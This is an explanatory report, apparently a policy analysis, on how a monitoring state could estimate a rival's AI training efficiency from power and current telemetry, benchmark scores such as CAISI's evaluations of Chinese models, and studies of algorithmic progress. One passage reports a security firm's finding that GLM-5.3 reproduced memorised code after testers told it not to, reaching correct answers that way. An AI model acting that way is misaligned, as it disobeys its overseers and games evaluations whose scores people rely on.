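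Hardware failures force developers to repeat work. Chips in a large cluster fail often enough that developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* treats the lost time as the time spent saving plus the time spent redoing work. Saving for 5 seconds every 10 minutes takes up under 1 percent of the run. If a failure occurred every three hours, the developer would lose about five minutes of progress each time, or a further 3 percent. The loss is much larger when a developer abandons a run and starts over. Doing so after two weeks would add almost a quarter to the compute of a 60-day run.

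Experiments are a bigger source of error than any of these. Before the final run, developers train many smaller models to compare methods, often on the same cluster. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up only a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It also notes that experiments use chips less intensively, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug.

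Suppose that the final run takes 20 percent of a site's chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, and experiments take the other 80 percent at 20 percent utilization. The site then performs three times as many operations as the final run. If the state attributed all of them to the final run, the host would look a third as efficient as it is. If the state also assumed 40 percent utilization for everything, it would estimate five times as many operations as the final run used, and the host would look a fifth as efficient.

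The state could avoid this if it knew which chips did the final run and when. Chip logs may not be enough because, as Erben and colleagues point out, they cannot show how much of a chip's utilization came from each job sharing it. The developer would have to keep other jobs off the chips doing the final run, which might be slower, and the state would have to trust or check the developer's account of which jobs were part of that run.

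An agreement would also have to define which work counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, which leaves out discarded experiments. They would also leave out the generation of synthetic training data, because a developer can reuse the data for other models. They note, though, that the EU's AI Act mentions generating such data among the relevant activities, and according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidance includes it. The two definitions could give widely different totals if a large model generated the host's data.

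### Recognising training in power and current records

To separate a final run from other work, the state would first have to recognise training. During training, chips alternate in cycles of about a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. Because all the chips wait for each other, their power draw rises and falls together, and this rhythm should be visible in the building's power supply.

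Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm in simulated power records. In each five-minute record, one large job, either training or inference, took 90 percent of the peak power, and several small training jobs shared the rest. Their method tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, as it would when hardware overheats or a network link becomes congested. When the operator ran training openly, the method detected at least 96 percent of the records whose large job was training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

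The meter can be modest, but it must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. The false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute record, so a state that checked one facility all day would get about three false alarms. When Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

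The study's weakness is that every record came from a model. The training part rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference part and have not checked it against real records, because facility-scale power data are proprietary. They also stress that the method detects a regular rhythm and does not establish that the computation is training. Processing users' requests in large batches can produce a similar pattern. Detection also does not give the size of the job, so it cannot replace the calculations above.

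Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was idling and two stages of answering users' requests, and raised an alarm when the current no longer resembled them. It needed no examples of training. On the test day it detected all 188 scored episodes of training, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

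These results depend on a complete recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the program signaled an alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Some other gaps made it miss training without raising any alarm. He suggests running a known training job as a check, which exposed one such failure. The test covered only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one. The probe recorded fluctuations in current but did not measure voltage, so its data cannot be converted into energy or FLOP. The data can show that a chip did something other than the declared work, and when that activity started.

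Two earlier studies that Kimpson reviews, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, instead trained classifiers on examples of each kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp used the current a chip draws to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on types of model that were not in the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. Such a classifier could help a state decide which chip-hours to include, provided it worked on the host's hardware as well as on the hardware used to train it.

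### What a load profile could add

A load profile, which records power over time, could show how long a run lasted, when it stopped and restarted, and whether it had distinct phases, none of which can be determined from total energy use alone.

The evidence is strongest for measurements of duration. The V100 experiment logged the start and end of each job automatically from the chips' activity, and Kimpson's monitor detected the start of training within seconds. The simulated facility records suggest that an external meter could do the same for a whole cluster. Nobody has tested this on a real run lasting months, when the power used by other jobs in the building may also vary.

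The rhythm could also reveal the number of training steps. At one step a second, a 60-day run has 5.2 million steps. If the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each step takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Dividing by six gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step, but the state could not tell a large model trained on small batches from a small model trained on large ones. This calculation is only an illustration, and none of the studies attempted it.

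Interruptions should appear as sudden drops in power, and a state could subtract the idle time. But it would not know whether the developer had resumed from a checkpoint or started again with a new recipe. If the developer had started again, the computation before the drop would not belong to the final model. None of the published tests tried to measure interruptions in a large run.

Separating pretraining from post-training would be the most useful, because the efficiency ratio depends on which stages the compute figure includes. There is some reason to expect the two stages to look different to sensors, since reinforcement learning includes generating answers, which resembles inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation also gives fine-tuning a slower rhythm than pretraining, with deeper drops in power. However, these differences are assumptions of the simulation, and the rhythms of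 the two stages overlap in range. Kimpson's monitor flagged fine-tuning on the H200 as undeclared work but did not identify the kind of training. For now, a state that wanted separate figures for the two stages would have to rely on the host's declaration.

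## How well benchmark scores measure a rival's model

The efficiency formula also needs the host model's capability score, C. No single benchmark can measure C for long, because each one distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues address this by combining many benchmarks.

### How many benchmarks become one score

Their equation predicts the share of a benchmark's questions that a model will answer correctly:

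score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply the score climbs as capability passes difficulty. α is high when the questions are about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent.

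The scale needs a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so Ho and colleagues set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The equation then predicts a WinoGrande score of 83 percent for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and 93 percent for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). A harder benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3 would separate the two models more widely, with predicted scores of 23 and 88 percent.

Ho and colleagues assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own testing and the rest from outside sources. A program adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the equation fits the known scores as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable values of C, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

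As a check, Ho and colleagues compared C with the time horizons published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human needs for the tasks that the model completes at a set success rate. They fitted a line from C to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. The R-squared was 0.85, so C accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The median R-squared for single benchmarks was 0.62. The line gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

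A state should give that figure limited weight. A high R-squared is easier to get across models whose time horizons range from minutes to hours than among models with similar horizons, which are the ones a state would want to compare. Time horizons are also measured on test tasks, so they can't show that C tracks performance in real work.

The score is even less reliable for detecting sudden progress. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of improvement within two to three months, but their method falsely found an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations without one.

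### What distorts the score

Saturated tests, on which models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, are one source of error. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, gives an example. All five models compared scored at least 95 percent on each of three competition-level mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 42 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

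The sigmoid is almost flat near the top, so converting a high score back into C magnifies any error in the score. A one-percentage-point error shifts C nearly nine times as far at 97 percent as at 50 percent. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Developers can also train models for well-known tests, or report only the tests their models do well on. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 was one point behind Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private.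 These results can't show whether DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public tests or V4 is weaker at the kinds of task in the private ones.

The choice of tests strongly affects the efficiency estimate. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain about 0.55 points of C a year, so a six-month gap is about 0.27 points. With k at 0.168, that gap multiplies the efficiency ratio by five, so a state that relied on DeepSeek's selection of tests would estimate the company's efficiency at five times the figure that a state relying on CAISI's selection would get. The worked example in the section on the formula used score errors of only 0.05.

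Contamination is a more specific problem: if the test questions or their answers were in the training data, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after testers had told it not to, and reached correct answers that way, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting only correct answers would not have revealed this.

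Testers can avoid contamination by writing new tasks. The Israeli firm A Security did so in November 2026 by generating web applications with planted security flaws that no model could have seen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, and both matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. So new tasks do not always lower Chinese models' rankings. But A Security ran each model only three times, inside its own system of four cooperating agents, and included no Anthropic model.

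Some developers also specialise, which a single number can't represent. Ho and colleagues find that Anthropic's Claude models do better than their C predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a more recent example. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world on a general index that month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a text ranking by the testing site Arena. Yet in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide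 margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast.

The host's efficiency ratio depends on how much weight the tester gives to each kind of task. CAISI weights five subject areas equally. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on their score. A state could calculate a separate ratio for each subject area and see how much the ratios differ.

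Reasoning models usually score higher when they spend more computation on each answer. The training figure excludes that computation, so the formula would attribute the higher scores to the host's training methods. CAISI limits this computation with a budget of weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count for 23 percent, and all input tokens, including text the model rereads, count for another 2 percent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 515,000 weighted tokens. That is about half the PortBench budget of a million, but slightly more than CAISI allows for a task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. Giving models the same budget makes their scores easier to compare, but it may cut off a model that would have succeeded with a larger one.

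The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, records what has happened and carries out the actions the model chooses. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the harness, the instructions to the model and the token budget. A state that compared its own result for the host's model with another tester's published score for the reference model could mistake a difference in testing methods for a gap in ability.

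Even the same test setup may suit one model better than another. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

### What the state would be able to test

The monitoring state is best off if the host publishes the model's weights, the trained values of its parameters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own cloud servers, so neither developer could see the test questions or change the model between runs. To check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results. It ran a compressed 8-bit version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai offers users.

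Even open weights may not be available in time for an evaluation. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

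If the host offers the model only through a public interface, every test question passes through the host's servers. A private test may then stop being private, and the host could give suspected testers a weaker or stronger model than its customers get. Filters may also block some requests. CAISI tested the leading American models with such filters switched off, in versions the public can't use, but a rival state would have little reason to offer the same access. The testers would then have to exclude the blocked tasks or accept a score that is too low.

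Without access to the model, the state would have only the developer's claims. The DeepSeek V4 results suggest that such claims could make a model look about six months more advanced than independent tests would.

Some models may never reach the public. Telemetry would then give the training compute, but there would be no score to put in the formula. The state could predict a score only by assuming that the host had kept its previous training recipe. If the host used three times as much compute as for its last public model, the predicted rise would be 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18. Because this prediction assumes that efficiency hasn't improved, the state can't use it to detect an improvement.

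A host might also release a weakened version, such as a smaller or more heavily filtered model. The state would then pair the strong model's compute with the weak one's score and underestimate the host's efficiency. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model for fear of misuse, so a foreign state testing only its widely available models would have missed the company's strongest cyber abilities.

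A late release causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the field's efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model released three months late will look about a third less efficient than contemporaries released as soon as they were ready. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing, which would change the ratio by only 7 percent. With telemetry, the state would know when the training run ended and could date the model from then, provided that it also had training dates for the comparison models.

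### Governments' own tests of rival models

Several of these difficulties are already familiar to CAISI, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its scoring method is close to that of Ho and colleagues, but it uses the result of each individual task instead of the average for each benchmark. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. There is no slope α, so every task has an equally steep curve. CAISI then rescales θ so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In the May 2026 edition, DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each with a margin of 28. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, and on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

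The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading American ones. Later evaluations give the gap as a lag, the time since American developers released a model of similar ability.

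| Chinese model | Tester | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | NIST | Apparently cyber ability | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

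The table's GLM-5.3 figures come from news reports. The Straits Times reports NIST's estimate, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports Epoch AI's, which compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Ho and colleagues' trend, each month of lag changes the efficiency ratio by a factor of about 1.3, so lags of four and eight months give estimates that differ about threefold.

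Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, put the gap in October 2026 at only 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg compared the top scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. That percentage can't be converted into months or compute without knowing how hard the remaining questions are. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to chips and American companies made distillation harder.

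All these figures can change without any change in the Chinese models. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on the general index between July and September as American companies released new models. The index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, later changed its method, which lowered Chinese models slightly further.

The American tests have critics, partly because the tester has an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 findings with the words "American AI dominates". An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* points out that two of DeepSeek V4's largest deficits are on CAISI's own tests. The commenter thinks DeepSeek more likely tuned V4 to public benchmarks, but adds that a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

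Some evidence counts against the charge of bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and V4 also trailed badly on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, which CAISI did not write. According to CAISI's July report, one of the two tests the commenter mentions, a set of hacking challenges, is public. CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In May 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best.

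In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security properties in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Capability scores aren't designed to find such differences.

Better measurements may also influence policy less than one would expect. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet many people in Washington still believe China is catching up.

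Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI has not published it. Publishing it would let China and independent researchers rerun the test, but developers could then train on it, and CAISI would need a new test for the next model.

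## What statistical studies of public models show

Researchers outside the AI companies already make estimates much like those a monitoring state would make. They use the training compute and measured performance of many public models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. They have no telemetry, and they estimate the pace of progress across the whole field rather than the efficiency of one developer. Developers don't publish their true efficiency, so researchers can only check these estimates against each other.

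### Estimates from older models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to a hundred computer vision systems and estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

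Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their formula predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text, and allows both to become more productive each year. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction each year. After an update to the data, the 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months. They also concluded that developers gained more from increased compute than from better algorithms over the period.

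These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and the language-model estimate covers only pretraining.

### Estimates that include recent models

The sixfold yearly gain in the worked example came from Ho and colleagues, who looked at the most capable models at each date. Anson Ho led both that study and the 2024 one. Depending on which Llama family supplies the slope k, the 95 percent intervals run from no progress at all to 50-fold a year. The researchers also tried other ways of analysing their data, with these results:

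| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models at each date | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, best recipes at each date | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models at each date | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, best recipes at each date | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Regression of score on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
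| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The differences come largely from k. Fitting one line through all the models makes k too high, as the section on the formula explained. The regression also includes release date, and its implied k of about 0.12 is too low. Compute and recipes improved together, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects on the scores.

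The direct comparison needs no k, but it compares models whose scores can differ. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose scores lay within 0.3 of each other, then measured how fast the lowest training compute in the group fell. With k at 0.168, two models at opposite ends of such a group would need compute that differed sixfold even if they shared a recipe. The result also depends heavily on where the group starts. The yearly gain is 400-fold for scores from 1.2 to 1.5 and tenfold for scores from 1.4 to 1.7. A monitoring state could reduce this error by using the efficiency formula to adjust for the remaining gap in scores.

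When Ho and colleagues put the known distilled models back in, the central estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold. This also let them add a Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose slope of 0.15 lies between those of Llama and Llama 3.1. A state watching a Chinese developer can take some reassurance that this slope is not wildly different from Meta's.

Other researchers have relied on these slopes with more confidence than the table justifies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a slope of 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index and treats the link between compute and capability as the best-measured of the four links in its model. Converting Ho and colleagues' central slope to that index gives only 4 or 5 points. A ten-point lead on the index corresponds to 4.7 times the compute at a slope of 6.5 and about 9 times at 4.5. The paper warns that the relation holds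 only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale, an assumption that experiments call into question.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues for international limits on AI development. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through those models gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

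| Score level | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

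The median is 16-fold a year. The average, calculated on a logarithmic scale with weights Scher chose by judgment, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Without the level at 45, the same weights give about 25-fold. He gives no weight to the levels at 50 and above because each line joins only two models released within two months of each other. After taking other studies into account, he guesses 20-fold overall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

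He also compared two models from one developer, which is closer to what a monitoring state would do. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold over a year at the same rate. The newer model reasons before it answers, though, and generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Before post-training, the two models performed about equally well on a different set of benchmarks, so reasoning does not explain the whole reduction.

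Epoch AI's review of this literature, also by Anson Ho, settles on the tenfold yearly gain quoted in the first section. Ho argues that several methods all indicate rapid progress and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recent studies share much of their data, including Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Ho led two of the main studies. If those estimates were wrong in the same direction over time, the error would affect every method.

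Several sources estimate efficiency gains of about threefold a year, but they do not all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that figure from the cost of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Anthropic's threefold figure, which the company describes as an informal estimate, concerns post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that similar headline figures like these have quite different explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review prepared for governments, gives a range of 2 to 6, which is below the central estimates of both MIRI and Epoch AI. A state using one of these numbers as its benchmark for normal progress would need to check that it describes training.

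### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, given some assumption about how fast compute grows.

Researchers can measure catch-up progress from existing models, but to measure frontier progress they must estimate results that nobody has observed, such as how well a 2012 method would perform with today's compute. They usually do this by training models of several sizes with the old method and extrapolating the trend to larger amounts of compute, as the efficiency formula does with its reference curve.

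Catch-up progress may well be faster than frontier progress. A follower can train on stronger models' outputs and copy published methods, and it already knows that the goal is achievable. Scher doesn't treat this as certain, because if returns to extra compute fall sharply at the frontier, matching the gain from a better algorithm would take more compute there.

A state that monitors a follower would mostly measure catch-up. The host's model reaches a score that an American model reached some months earlier, and telemetry shows how much less compute the host used. Whether that saving is impressive depends on how much an ordinary follower would have saved in the same time. Suppose the host matches a six-month-old American model with a third of its compute. If the compute an ordinary follower needs to reach a given score falls tenfold a year, it falls 3.2-fold in six months, so the host has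 done about as well as expected. If it falls threefold a year, the expected saving is only 1.7-fold, and the host is about 1.7 times as efficient as an ordinary follower. If it falls 60-fold a year, the expected saving is nearly eightfold, and the host is less than half as efficient. The state could know the host's compute exactly and still not know which of these was true.

A catch-up rate is a poor basis for long-term forecasts, because a country that caught up with the leaders would have no stronger models to learn from.

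For an agreement that caps training runs, catch-up is the right quantity to use, because the danger is that others can reproduce a known ability below the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3- to 60-fold a year to argue that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold. At those rates, the compute needed for a given ability would fall between 9-fold and 3,600-fold in two years.

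### How much depends on the choice of models

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher's estimate in an exchange of comments. He began with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any competent follower would look remarkably efficient by comparison. Shah thought that removing the two models would bring the estimate back to what earlier studies had found.

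When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the drop was large for removing one or two models.

His objection to the method itself holds up better. The yearly gain ranges from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level, and choices that should hardly matter change it a great deal. Only three models lie on the line at the level of 10, and Scher's tests show that removing one of them can change the yearly gain there from 70-fold to 1.15-fold or to ten million-fold, depending on which is removed. The level of 45 starts with Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but the field's algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the gain at that level is over 3,000-fold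 a year, which is also unrealistic.

The estimated gain also depends on the quality of the compute figures. The median is 13-fold a year with only the figures that Epoch AI grades "Confident", 16-fold (the main result) with the "Likely" ones added, and 70-fold with all the rest. This is partly because the method looks for the model that used the least compute at each level, so a compute figure that is far too low ends up on the line. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold because of a few such errors in the database. Telemetry would remove this problem for the host's models, but the state would still face it if it compared the host with the lowest-compute foreign models on a public list.

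Models missing from the data also distort the trend lines. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it is left out because no good estimate of its compute exists. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach each level up to 20, although weaker models without compute figures had probably reached the lowest levels before it. GPT-4's large compute therefore becomes the starting point even for levels that a smaller model could have reached.

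Scher answered that the results do not justify confidence in a particular number, but that most of them are well above threefold. Only three of the twelve levels in the table show less than a tenfold yearly fall. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, but still expected Scher's method to overstate the fall, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data, and partly because reasoning models use more computation on each answer. Scher replied that reasoning is a real improvement and that the cost of running a model is usually small compared with the value or danger of what it does. Shah thought the running cost does matter for the hardest tasks that are currently useful. A monitoring state could avoid this part of the dispute by giving both models the same budget per task, as CAISI does.

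Shah suggested separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither case accurately. This is another reason for a state to calculate a separate efficiency ratio against each of its leading companies.

### A forecast that came due

Both men also forecast the lowest training compute of any model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

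| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

The forecast date has passed, apparently without a published result. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since the forecasts, so a score of 65 on the current version does not show whether the forecasts were right. To check, someone would have to run the candidate models on the old benchmarks and have a credible training compute figure for the one that used the least.

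The result would have been weaker evidence than it seems anyway. The two central forecasts are close, and threefold progress a year would have produced a figure of about 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is inside Scher's interval and slightly above the top of Shah's. With forecast intervals this wide, one model in one year isn't enough to distinguish a threefold rate from a 20-fold rate. A monitoring state with a single new model from its rival would have the same difficulty.

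### One developer's level against the field's average

The most serious objection for a monitoring state concerns the differences between developers. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 language-model study treats all developers as equally efficient in any given year. He keeps that study's formula but adds a term for each developer's own advantage. In its simplest form, which ignores the size of the model, it reads:

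ln L = ln B − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀) − βε

L is the model's prediction error and D is the amount of training data. Y is the release year, Y₀ is the starting year and B is a constant. β measures how fast the error falls with more data, and g measures how fast it falls each year at the same amount of data. The yearly growth in efficiency is g / β. The new term, ε, is the developer's advantage over its contemporaries. A developer with ε = ln 2 reaches the same error as an average contemporary would with twice as much data. The 2024 study leaves out ε, which is the quantity a monitoring state needs to estimate.

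Leaving out the quality of developers' methods doesn't bias the estimates if efficient and inefficient developers use the same amounts of data. Whitfill doubts that they do, because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods, so β comes out too high and yearly progress looks too slow. If developers with better methods can lead the market with modest amounts of data and so never scale up, β comes out too low and progress looks too fast.

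To see how large the error could be, Whitfill generated artificial results for the real dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and efficiency was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Whitfill also found a hint about the direction of the error. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. Taken at face value, that gap would make the study's growth rate about nine times too high. If the error applied to the whole threefold yearly gain, the true gain would be only 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two results could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study itself attributes the gap to the larger scale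 of its models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also provides some evidence against so large a correction, estimating progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. Ho has nonetheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The same error would distort a state's estimate of one host's level of efficiency. If the host's model has a 2 percent lower prediction error than a contemporary trained on the same amount of data, the host is about 6 percent more efficient with β at 0.37 and about 66 percent more efficient with β at 0.04. If the two models had equal prediction errors, β would drop out and only the amounts of data would matter, for the same reason that k drops out of the efficiency formula when two scores are equal.

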